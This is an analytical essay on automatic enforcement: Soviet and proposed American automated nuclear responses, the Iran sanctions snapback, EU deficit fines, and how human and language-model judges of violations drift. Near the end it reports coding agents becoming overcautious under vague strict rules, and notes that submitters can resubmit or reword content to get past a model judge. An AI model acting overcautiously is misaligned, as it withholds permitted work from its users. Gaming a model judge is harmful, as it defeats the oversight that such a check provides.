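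The best-known case came on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The extra launches raised the alert to "missile attack", but they did not confirm the first, because the same software had repeated the same kind of error. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked the satellite's visual picture, saw no missiles and reported a false alarm. He also reasoned, independently of any sensor, that an attack out of the blue was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the new system was not yet reliable.

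Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger, because other officers would probably have recognised the error and the leaders could at most have sent the preliminary command at that stage. He makes the same point about January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear suitcase, but Podvig doubts that he did.

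None of these alarms would have met Perimeter's conditions, because no bombs exploded. Waiting for explosions protects against faulty radars and satellites better than any improvement to the radars could. But the alarms could have led frightened leaders to send the preliminary command, which would have removed one safeguard.

### Russia's declared triggers, 2020 and 2024

Perimeter's conditions were secret, but Russia now publishes the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. A presidential decree listed them in June 2020, and another revised the list in November 2024, two days after news broke that the United States would let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia.

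| Event | 2020 doctrine | 2024 doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles launched at Russia or its allies | Reliable data on the launch | Same |
| Aircraft, cruise missiles and drones | Not listed | Reliable data on a massive launch and on their crossing the border |
| Attack with conventional weapons | If it endangers the existence of the state | If it critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |

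Both versions include launch on warning, since "reliable data" about missiles in flight can come only from early-warning systems. Soviet planners had avoided relying on such data. Podvig notes that the text does not explicitly require the attack to be nuclear, and that actually adopting launch on warning would make every false alarm more dangerous. He also doubts that procedures have changed much, because the reasons for waiting still hold and the wording may be meant to keep opponents uncertain.

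Events since then support his doubt. In March 2025 Russia reported shooting down 337 Ukrainian drones in one night, which looks like a massive launch across the border, and it did not respond with nuclear weapons. The doctrine lists conditions that make nuclear use possible but do not require it. In Kaplow's terms, "reliable", "massive" and "critically" are standards, and the president decides afterwards what they meant. The written conditions changed substantially in 2024, but nobody outside the Kremlin can tell whether Russia's actual threshold for nuclear use changed.

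### An American dead hand

In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin proposed in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States consider automating its own nuclear response. They argue that new weapons leave a president too little time to decide. A land-based ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take six, and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without any warning.

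They consider four remedies. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for instance by putting missiles on trucks and trains. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. It could place missiles close to its rivals to frighten them into arms control. Or it could build a command system based on artificial intelligence. The president would choose responses in advance, and the system would detect an attack, select one of those responses and direct it.

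Lowther and McGiffin say that the American system would go well beyond Perimeter, because it would assess the incoming threat and determine the response. It would also lose Perimeter's main advantage, which was that leaders could wait for explosions. The American system would act on warnings, the kind of evidence that proved false in 1978, 1979 and 1983. Lowther and McGiffin also concede that a program can't learn nuclear war by repetition, as it can the board game Go. Any training data would have to come from exercises and simulations, whose realism depends on their authors' guesses about what an attack would look like.

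In *Strangelove redux*, a report for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) described the proposal as giving artificial intelligence control over the launch button. That is a fair description of the fourth option, but Lowther and McGiffin wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time for decisions, whichever remedy the country chose. In September 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre and promoted the technology almost everywhere else, said nuclear command was the one area where he would hold back.

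The argument almost entirely leaves out American missile submarines, which is its most serious weakness. Some are always at sea, where a missile that arrives in six minutes cannot destroy them, so a president doesn't have to fire within six minutes to retaliate. Someone must still survive to give the order, but a clear line of succession or the delegation that Blair described would meet that need without a machine that reacts to radar.

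### Promises of human control

Governments have since begun to promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made a similar commitment with it that year. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The following month, Congress made it US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. Russia was not a party to any of these statements, and none of them provides for inspection.

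The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so software could interpret sensor data, estimate the size of the attack and recommend a response, leaving the president a few minutes to approve or reject it. The 2022 commitments also cover the actions that inform the decision, which would include a job like Petrov's. Neither specifies how much freedom the human must have, so both might allow a launch decided by three officers in a bunker with a checklist and no working telephone line.

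Petrov could use his judgement partly because he did not trust his equipment. Podvig writes that the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems helped reduce the danger, because operators expected errors and interpreted strange signals accordingly. Operators of a better system would see fewer false alarms but have less reason to doubt them.

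## Automatic return of sanctions: the Iran snapback

Unlike Perimeter, which relied on sensors to establish that an attack had happened, the United Nations mechanism for restoring sanctions on Iran, known as the snapback, relies on a letter. When a government that belongs to the 2015 nuclear deal reports a serious breach, sanctions return after 30 days unless the UN Security Council votes to keep them lifted. No instrument or court has to confirm the breach, so it matters a great deal who may send the letter. Governments disputed this in 2020 and again in 2025, and they had not settled the second dispute by late 2026.

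### How the mechanism works

The Security Council began imposing sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme in 2006. In a July 2015 deal with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union, Iran accepted strict limits on the programme in return for sanctions relief. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which lifted the earlier sanctions. Western governments risked being unable to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, because Russia or China could veto any attempt to do so.

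Paragraph 11 of the resolution was meant to remove that risk. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing from an independent organisation that follows the Council, sets out the steps. A participant notifies the Council of "significant non-performance", which starts a 30-day clock. If, within ten days, no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief, the Council's president must propose one and put it to a vote. If the Council does not adopt a resolution within the 30 days, the old sanctions return without any further decision.

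A resolution needs votes in favour from nine of the Council's 15 members and no veto from the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). Paragraph 11 keeps these rules but reverses the question the Council votes on.

| | Ordinary sanctions vote | Snapback vote |
|---|---|---|
| What the resolution would do | Impose sanctions | Keep sanctions lifted |
| Result if it fails | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
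| Result if 14 members vote for it and Russia vetoes it | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Result if 14 members vote for it and Britain vetoes it | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

Russia and China can still use their vetoes, but only against the sanctions relief they want to preserve. The accuser doesn't need a veto of its own. Germany, for example, could send the letter and rely on a permanent member to veto continued relief or on seven members to withhold their votes. The mechanism is fail-deadly for Iran because sanctions would return even if the Council did nothing for 30 days.

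Once a government sends a letter alleging "significant non-performance," the snapback leaves little room for judgment, as Schelling advised for threats. The accuser has much more discretion before sending the letter, because "significant non-performance" is a standard in Kaplow's terms and the accuser alone applies it. Iran began exceeding the deal's written limits in 2019, but the European governments did not send a letter until 2025, so Iran was in breach for six years without triggering the snapback.

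### The American attempt of 2020

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. In August 2020 his administration asked the Security Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was about to expire, and only the Dominican Republic voted with it. Six days after the vote, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo delivered a letter invoking the snapback.

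His legal argument was that Resolution 2231 lists the United States by name among the "JCPOA participants" (the JCPOA is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the deal's formal title). The Council had never amended that list. On his reading, leaving the deal ended American obligations under it but not the rights granted by the resolution.

Thirteen of the Council's 15 members objected. Most of them reasoned that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant, even if a list from 2015 named it as one. Trump's own memorandum of May 2018 was titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA", which weakened Pompeo's case. The American reading would also have let a country abandon its commitments under a deal and keep the power to punish others under it. But the literal argument was not absurd, since a smart contract that checked the sender against the list in the resolution would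 have accepted the letter.

Indonesia, the Council's president that month, said it was in no position to act, and no vote took place. The United States treated the lack of a vote as a failure to extend sanctions relief, and on 19 September it announced that UN sanctions were back in force. Almost no other government agreed. Secretary-General António Guterres declined to restore the UN's system for enforcing sanctions because it was uncertain whether the process had begun. President Joe Biden's administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

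The automatic response therefore depended on whether officials accepted that a state had triggered it. Paragraph 11 does not say who decides whether a notification is valid, so the Council's president and the Secretary-General in effect decided by doing nothing.

### From the letter to the deadline in 2025

The power to restore sanctions was due to lapse on 18 October 2025, when the Council was to end its consideration of Iran's nuclear programme. Britain, France and Germany, known as the E3, also wanted to finish before Russia took over the Council's rotating presidency in October. They sent their letter on 28 August.

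The letter said that Iran held more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. Some of it was enriched to 60%, although the deal allowed only 3.67% and weapons need about 90%. Inspectors could no longer check the stockpile. In June the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran's parliament suspended cooperation with the agency.

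The E3 offered to postpone the snapback if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The deal did not oblige Iran to negotiate with a country that had left it, so the E3 were using the threat of sanctions to get more than compliance.

On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming inspections. They kept the text secret, and *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) notes that the two sides described it slightly differently. The Europeans considered the agreement inadequate because it set no dates for access to the bombed sites.

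South Korea, the Council's president in September, had meanwhile introduced the resolution that paragraph 11 required. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief, nine members voted against and two abstained. A week later Russia and China proposed extending the deal's deadlines by six months, and the vote was again four to nine with two abstentions. Both resolutions fell five votes short of passing, so no permanent member needed to use the reversed veto that had made the mechanism famous.

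By the E3's account, the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time. Russia's representative had already rejected this at the second vote, saying "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

### The case for the letter and the case against it

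The European case rests on the wording of paragraph 11. Britain's ambassador, Barbara Woodward, told the Council that it requires only that a participant report an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance". All three countries were still in the deal, held that belief and reported it. France added that the IAEA's reports showed Iran exceeding every limit in the deal.

Russia, China and Iran answered that the E3 had skipped the deal's own dispute procedure, which goes through a joint commission, foreign ministers and possibly an advisory board, and can take 35 days. Sedehi, in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, explains the argument that because the resolution includes the deal as an annex, a notification counts only after this procedure has failed. The E3 had started the procedure in January 2020 but then suspended it, and the later stages never took place. They had also used the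 same argument against Iran, saying it could not cut back its compliance without first exhausting the procedure.

By late August 2025 the E3 no longer had time for both the 35 days of dispute settlement and the 30 days at the Council. They would have had to begin by 14 August to finish before the mechanism expired. Starting on 28 August, they would have finished on 1 November.

This is the most serious objection to the letter, but the wording does not settle it. Paragraph 37 of the deal calls for the complaining country to describe its "good-faith efforts" to exhaust the procedure. That helps Iran because it suggests the procedure matters, but it also suggests that an honest attempt may be enough, which helps the E3. Paragraph 11 of the resolution mentions no earlier step. The E3 have the better reading of the resolution, though a court could reasonably disagree.

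Iran also disputed the E3's good faith. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the Cairo agreement had met the E3's concerns about inspections, and that he had reached an understanding with his French counterpart that American pressure then undid. France said Iran had refused even to clarify where about 450 kilograms of uranium were. Since neither side published its proposals, outsiders can't tell which side blocked a deal.

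The broadest objection, which lawyers call the "clean hands" argument, was that the E3 had broken the deal themselves. They had promised to help Iran trade, but their companies largely obeyed the American sanctions, and the E3 kept some of their own sanctions after October 2023, when the deal scheduled their removal. In a letter of July 2025, Araghchi went further, saying that the E3 had forfeited their status as participants, which would put them in the same position as the United States in 2020.

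The comparison is weak. The United States left by a public, formal act that anyone could verify. Someone would have to judge how bad Britain's conduct was to find that it had lost its status, and the deal appoints nobody to do that. Sedehi adds that the International Court of Justice has generally not accepted clean-hands arguments. He thinks Iran would do better to argue from reciprocity, since each side made its promises in return for the other's. Drafters of similar mechanisms, including the automatic challenges proposed for AI treaties, could avoid part of this dispute by specifying when a party loses the right to trigger them.

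### Why better inspections would not settle it

The two sides in the Iranian dispute disagree mainly about who has standing to declare a violation. The dispute over Soviet nuclear tests was about facts, so better measurements could bring the two governments closer together.

Iran told the Council that it had not breached the deal. But according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, China's delegate said that American pressure had left Iran "with no choice but to scale back its compliance", which accepts that Iran had stopped complying fully. Measurement error is also unlikely to explain the size of the stockpile. If the estimate were twice the true figure, Iran would still have been at about 20 times the limit.

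Perfect inspections would therefore not end the dispute. Russia could accept a complete IAEA account of Iran's uranium and still hold that no valid letter had arrived before 18 October 2025. The test-ban organisation in Vienna stays out of such arguments by leaving governments to judge violations, but that doesn't help when governments disagree about which of them may judge.

A dispute over facts also allows partial agreement, such as the American senators' view that any Soviet breaches had been slight. But a notification is either valid or void, and six Security Council resolutions bind every country if it is valid and none if it is void. Only an authority that both sides accept can settle the question, and the obvious authority is the Security Council, whose permanent members are the parties to the dispute.

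### Sanctions without a working committee

The restored resolutions prohibit Iran from enriching uranium and restrict its trade in arms, its shipping and its access to finance. The European Union reimposed its matching sanctions on 29 September 2025. Unlike in 2020, the website of the UN's sanctions committee for Iran now shows the measures as back in force. Russia has asked the Secretary-General to remove the notice, arguing that UN staff must not take sides.

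The committee hardly functions. The 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that created it, consists of all 15 Council members and decides by consensus. When the chair circulates a proposal, any member can block it by objecting within ten days. The mechanism's designers reversed the veto for restoring sanctions but not for administering them, so Russia and China couldn't stop the sanctions from returning but can still block most of the committee's work.

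According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), as of June the committee had held no meetings and had no chair. Russia and China had blocked an American update to the list of sanctioned people and companies. They had also blocked eight experts whom a senior UN official had proposed for a panel to investigate violations. The committee let through 13 requests to exempt assets from the freeze because nobody objected, but each time Russia and China wrote that they did not recognise the committee.

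Western governments argue that blocking the committee's work only confirms that the committee exists, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*. But blocking it proves little, since a country can object under protest to a body it considers illegitimate, as Russia and China say they are doing.

Council members could not agree on whether the Iran committee needed a chair, so they did not agree on who would lead any of the Council's committees in 2026, including those unrelated to Iran. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, reported in August that the posts were still unfilled. The Council was able to meet about Iran, however. In March, Russia objected that the topic was no longer on the agenda and forced a vote. It lost by eleven to two with two abstentions, and it could not use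 its veto because the vote was procedural.

On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a United States proposal to extend the expert panel's mandate for a year. The vote was again eleven to two with two abstentions, but this time vetoes applied, so the two votes against were enough to defeat the proposal. Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that the panel had never had any members and had not begun its investigation. It adds that a group of countries could set up its own monitoring team, as happened after a Russian veto ended the panel on North Korea in 2024. Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that on 1 October the United States was seeking a new multinational body to monitor the sanctions.

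Governments now apply two incompatible sets of rules to the same acts. According to an editorial from VOA, the American government's broadcaster, the United States says that Russia violated a restored UN resolution by giving Iran attack helicopters in January 2026. If Russia is right about the snapback, that resolution had lapsed and the same delivery broke no UN sanction.

The snapback may also have made Iran's programme harder to measure. Iran responded by saying it would suspend the Cairo agreement, and a year later inspectors still could not verify its stockpile. It's hard to tell how much the sanctions contributed, because Iran had already restricted inspections after the bombing of June 2025, and the United States and Israel went to war with it again in February 2026. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years according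 to *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026). The next day Russia and China again rejected the committee that would have to oversee any response.

### The European Union's deficit penalties

The European Union has a similar reversed vote for governments that borrow too much, but it has had the opposite problem. Its rules limit a country's annual budget deficit to 3% of its economic output. In 2003 France and Germany exceeded the limit, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended moving them a step closer to penalties. Too few of the other countries' finance ministers voted for this, and the ministers suspended the process. The EU's court annulled the suspension in 2004, but neither country paid a fine.

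In 2011, during the euro debt crisis, the EU reversed the voting rule for fining countries that use the euro. A fine that the Commission recommends now takes effect unless a large majority of governments rejects it within ten days. A few friendly governments can no longer block a fine, just as Russia and China could not block the return of sanctions on Iran.

The new rule was tested in July 2016, when finance ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to cut their deficits. Spain's deficit had been about 5% of output the year before, and its fine could have reached 0.2% of output, or roughly €2 billion. The Commission recommended a fine of zero for each country. The governments did not reject this, so the near-automatic penalty took effect at zero. By the time the EU rewrote its budget rules in 2024, no country had paid a fine for an excessive deficit.

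Reversing a vote makes a penalty hard to block once proposed, so political pressure shifts to the proposer. In 2016 a reporter asked the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, why it had been lenient with France, and he answered "because it is France". The Commission has to work with every government it might fine, and no one else can recommend a fine. Under the snapback, any participant could act alone. This made it more likely that a participant would eventually send the letter, but also that others would deny its right to do so, whereas nobody disputes the Commission's right to recommend a fine.

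## How people and language models shift the line when they judge violations

Many rules don't define a violation by a number, so somebody has to decide whether a breach of the Iran deal is "significant", whether a post is harassment, or whether a research proposal is unethical. When people make such decisions repeatedly, they can become stricter or more lenient without anyone intending it. Companies now give some of this work to language models. A model doesn't get used to the cases it judges as a person does, but its line moves when somebody changes the model or its instructions.

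### Blue dots, threatening faces and unethical proposals

People widen a category when examples of it become rarer, an effect called prevalence-induced concept change. In 2018 the psychologist David Levari and five colleagues reported seven experiments on it in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*. In the simplest, people looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range. That share then stayed the same for one group and gradually fell to 6% for the other. As blue dots became rarer, the second group began to call dots blue that they had called purple at the start.

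The effect remained when the researchers told people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked people to stay consistent and offered them money for doing so. It also appeared when the share of blue dots dropped suddenly.

Two of the experiments used judgements closer to enforcement. In one, people judged which of 800 computer-generated faces were threatening. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see threats in faces they had earlier considered harmless. In the other, people played members of an ethics committee and decided which of 240 research proposals to allow. They rejected proposals they would have allowed before once unethical ones became rare.

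The dot experiments provide the strongest evidence, because the researchers knew each dot's colour and could measure exactly how far the line had moved. They had to rank the faces and proposals using other people's ratings. A real ethics committee has written guidance, earlier decisions for comparison and applicants who complain, so its standards would probably shift more slowly than those in the experiments.

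In another version, blue dots became more common, and people narrowed their idea of blue. This suggests they compared each dot with recent ones rather than with a fixed standard.

Feedback can reverse the effect. In 2021 Wanyi Lyu, Levari and colleagues reported that when blue dots were rare, people who learned after each dot whether they had been right became less willing to call a doubtful dot blue. Only people without feedback widened the category. The result with feedback fits older work on visual search. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. A baggage screener who almost never finds a knife may therefore start to miss knives, while a content moderator who rarely learns whether a removal was right may start to remove milder posts.

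### Damage that engineers learned to accept

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a shift in the opposite direction in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings sealed these joints, and under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage the rings. But after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one ring to a depth of about a twentieth of an inch.

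The engineers investigated, calculated that a ring could take more damage and still seal, noted that a second ring sat behind it, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Later flights came back with more damage. Each time, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted, and the shuttle's safe return seemed to support them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to regard repeated departures from its own standard as normal. She stressed that hardly anyone thought they were breaking a rule. The engineers followed NASA's procedures for reviewing anomalies, and those procedures led them to widen the standard.

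Relaxing a standard is sometimes justified. The American government was right to raise its correction for Soviet nuclear tests, because it had new evidence about the rock. The shuttle engineers also had some test data, but they relied partly on the safe return of earlier flights, which was weak evidence for the same reason that Perimeter's trouble-free years were. Twenty-four safe flights rule out only failure rates above about 12%, at 95% confidence.

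Vaughan studied one organisation, and chose it because the outcome was a disaster. Many other organisations must have accepted similar anomalies without an accident, so her history shows how the process works but not how often it ends badly.

The two kinds of shift seem to need different conditions. Widening is more likely when a person's job is to find violations, violations are becoming rare, flagging a case takes little effort, and nobody tells them whether their flags were right. Normalisation is more likely when the same breach keeps recurring without visible harm and enforcing the rule would hold up the judge's own work. Both could happen in the same factory. A visiting safety inspector who finds fewer hazards every year might start to write up faded labels, while the shift manager no longer notices that a machine guard has been missing since spring. This account of the conditions is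 an inference from laboratory experiments and a historical case study, which are very different kinds of evidence.

### How a language model applies a written policy

Suppose an online forum bans "threats of violence" and uses a language model to enforce the ban. For each post, the forum's software builds a prompt containing the policy, the post and an instruction to answer "violation" or "allowed". The model calculates a probability for each possible next word. The software picks the most likely word, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, and hides the post if the word is "violation".

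Suppose one forum member writes to another, "If you eat the last slice, I'll kill you." The forum's language model gives "violation" a probability of 40% and "allowed" 60%, so the post stays up. The next day the forum switches to a newer model, which gives "violation" 60%, and the forum removes the same joke. Adding "if in doubt, remove" to the prompt might have had the same effect. Removal depends on the policy, the rest of the prompt, the model and the settings for choosing a word. Users can usually read only the policy, and an employee can change the other three in an afternoon without telling anyone.

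The forum may not know that its model has changed. Most companies rent their models from a developer, which retires old versions and may give a new version the same name. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 the same 500 prime numbers and asked whether each was prime. The share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the test included only primes. When they tried other numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime", so neither version was checking whether the numbers were prime. The model had lost little or no ability, but its usual answer had flipped. A similar flip in a model that judges whether posts break a rule would take the forum from removing almost every post to removing almost none.

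A model that receives each case in a separate prompt doesn't have access to earlier cases, so it can't drift the way Levari's volunteers did. An operator can reintroduce the problem, though, by putting many cases into one prompt, where the model may compare them, or by training the model on its reviewers' latest decisions. With such training, the model learns the reviewers' drift, much as a classifier trained on seismologists' past decisions learns their mistakes.

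### Concept drift and a quota of flags

In machine learning, concept drift means that the relation between a model's inputs and the correct answer changes over time. Suppose a bank trained its fraud monitor on data from a year in which 1 in 100 transfers to newly opened accounts was fraudulent. The next year, more criminals use such accounts and the figure rises to 20 in 100. The transfers look the same as before, but the monitor still judges them by the old fraud rate. If customers had merely made more of these transfers and the fraud rate had stayed at 1 in 100, only the mix of cases would have changed.

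In concept drift, the meaning of the evidence changes while the monitor stays the same, unlike with the dots, where the people judging the colours changed. The usual remedy is to retrain the monitor on recent cases, which makes it more accurate but also changes what triggers it. A customer whose transfers went through last year may find them blocked after the update.

A monitor can also have a relative standard built into its design. Suppose it ranks 10,000 cases a day by how suspicious they look and flags the top 1%, because the company only has enough staff to review 100. Assume the ranking is perfect, with every serious case above every harmless one.

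| Serious cases that day | Cases flagged | Serious cases among the flags | Harmless cases flagged | Serious cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 5 | 95 | 0 |

The monitor flags 100 cases every day, so a manager who watches only that number can't tell a crisis from a quiet week. On the quiet day, 95 of the 100 flagged cases are harmless, even though the monitor has ranked every case correctly. If the reviewers assume that a flagged case must have something wrong with it, they may start to find violations among the 95. If the company then trains the monitor on their findings, it will learn to classify mild cases as violations and will continue to do so after the reviewers have gone.

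A fixed cut-off would avoid this problem. If the monitor flagged every case that scored above 0.9, the number of flags could fall to five on a quiet day. But a new version of the monitor may give 0.85 to a case that the old version scored above 0.9, so a fixed cut-off applies the same standard only as long as the monitor stays the same.

### Criteria that change during grading

Companies often check a model judge by comparing its verdicts with a person's, which assumes the person has settled criteria. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine industry practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks on language model output. The practitioners graded outputs as good or bad, and the tool suggested criteria and looked for checks that matched the grades.

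The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Some added a criterion after seeing a kind of error they had not expected, and others reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. The models of 2024 have since been replaced, but better models would not necessarily remove the drift, because it was the people who changed their criteria.

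Some of this drift is learning, since a person who has read a hundred answers probably has a better idea of a good one than a person who has read three. But if someone decides at the fiftieth of a hundred answers that a missing date is an error, the first 49 grades follow one rule and the rest follow another, and a model judge trained or tested on all of them has no consistent rule to match. Regrading the early answers at the end would fix this, but the grader would have to grade about half the answers twice.

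### The same case with another wording or on another day

Robodebt applied the same wrong formula to everyone, so a person could at least work out the error and predict the next letter. A language model used as a judge, by contrast, may give different verdicts on the same case. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, tested leading models on 500 hard questions from real court cases, asking several times which side should win. The models sometimes changed their answers, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. *Rating Roulette* (2025), by Rajarshi Haldar and Julia Hockenmaier, found that models often gave the same piece of writing different scores on different runs.

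Repeating a question and taking the majority verdict reduces this kind of inconsistency. Suppose a judge is right about a case 95% of the time and its errors are independent from run to run. Two runs then disagree 9.5% of the time, but the majority of three is wrong only 0.7% of the time. However, voting can't remove a bias that every run shares.

Resubmitting also helps people get around a rule. If a forbidden advertisement has a 20% chance of passing on each attempt, an advertiser who submits it five times has a 67% chance of getting it through at least once. A human reviewer would probably recognise it by the third attempt.

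The law professor Jonathan Choi reported in 2025 that models' readings of legal texts also depended heavily on how he phrased the question and on which model he used. All these studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well answer a given question more consistently. But an operator who switches to a newer model for that reason replaces the model for every case at once.

### Judging compliance with the EU AI Act

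*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far models differ in strictness. It tests whether models can judge compliance with the European Union's AI Act, which places its heaviest ordinary duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. By some estimates, assessing one system's compliance takes up to two and a half days and costs €7,500, so companies and regulators would like to automate part of it.

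Because real compliance documents are mostly confidential, Marino and colleagues had a language model write 120 excerpts from the technical documentation of imaginary systems. The excerpts covered eight uses and five articles of the Act, on subjects such as risk management, data and human oversight. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and planted problems in the rest. Three legal experts, from a team of six law students, graduates and qualified lawyers, read each excerpt and scored the probability that it complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Ten models then did the same task with almost the same instructions.

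The table compares five of the models with the middle score of the three experts. Weighted kappa measures agreement, counting large differences more heavily than small ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Average difference from the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.23 points stricter |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.07 points stricter |
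| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.46 points more lenient |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.19 points stricter |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.74 points more lenient |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts, which is close agreement for such a subjective task. But the models differed in how strictly they applied the same law to the same documents. OpenAI's o3 mini gave a higher score than the experts on 54% of the excerpts and a lower one on under 2%. The larger model, o3, was nearly a point stricter on average.

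GPT-5 gave scores about half a point lower on average than GPT-4o, an older model from the same company, so an upgrade could change which systems pass. For example, a compliance office might send every system that scores below 3 to its lawyers. If GPT-4o gives exactly 3 to 200 of the office's 1,000 systems, and GPT-5 marks half of those down by a point, the office would send 100 more systems to its lawyers after the upgrade, although neither the Act nor the systems have changed.

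Marino and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to be "harsh" and "critical". This made it less lenient but worse on the three other measures, including agreement with the experts. The new wording changed which systems ended up on each side of the line, rather than simply moving the line to where the experts had put it.

The experts did not agree very well with each other either. They scored 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, which the researchers call moderate. One credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one who leaned about 0.9 points strict and one who leaned about 0.6 points lenient. The gap between them was about three times the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

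Replacing a panel of people with one model might therefore make verdicts more uniform, but the model's lean toward strictness or leniency then applies to every company, like the faulty upgrade in England's motorway cameras. When three people score a document, taking the middle score limits the influence of a very strict scorer, and a company that draws a strict panel one year may draw a lenient one the next.

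Agreement is also easier to reach on invented documents than on real ones. A language model was instructed to write the violations in AIReg-Bench, and other models may find these easier to spot than violations a company has hidden or failed to notice. The experts rated most of the excerpts as plausible, which partly answers this objection. A company that knows which model will read its documents could also adjust the wording until the score improves, a risk that Marino and colleagues mention. And since courts had not yet interpreted the Act, the experts' scores were themselves predictions. A later judgment from the EU's highest court could make answers that were scored as correct wrong, which would be concept drift in the strict sense.

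### Rules for coding agents mostly grow

Instructions to a model can also drift, because people keep adding to them. Programmers who use AI coding agents often keep a file of standing rules, which the software inserts into the model's prompt. A rule might ban a certain library or require tests before every commit (a saved change to the code). In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026), Cai, Li and colleagues collected 7,310 such rules from 83 open-source projects and studied how they changed.

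The researchers worked out the reasons for 511 changes. Of these, 322 added a rule, 163 edited one and only 26 deleted one. Even when developers were correcting a mistake by the AI, they wrote a new rule in 22 of 32 cases instead of editing an old one. Only nine of the 511 changes were made to clear out obsolete rules.

Adding a rule is easier than removing one. A developer who has just watched an agent delete the wrong file knows exactly what to forbid, but to remove an old rule, they have to find out why somebody wrote it and whether the danger has passed. Cai and colleagues cite an earlier study that called the steady growth of instruction files "catastrophic remembering" and found that writing down the reason for a rule made it easier to remove later.

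Rules on security and performance were exceptions. Developers rarely changed them, but most of those changes were deletions. Cai and colleagues suggest that such rules are hard to state precisely, and that vague but strict instructions make the agent overcautious, so developers delete them and rely on conventional testing tools. This explanation is plausible but rests on few cases. Security rules were changed only 21 times, and 13 of those changes were deletions.

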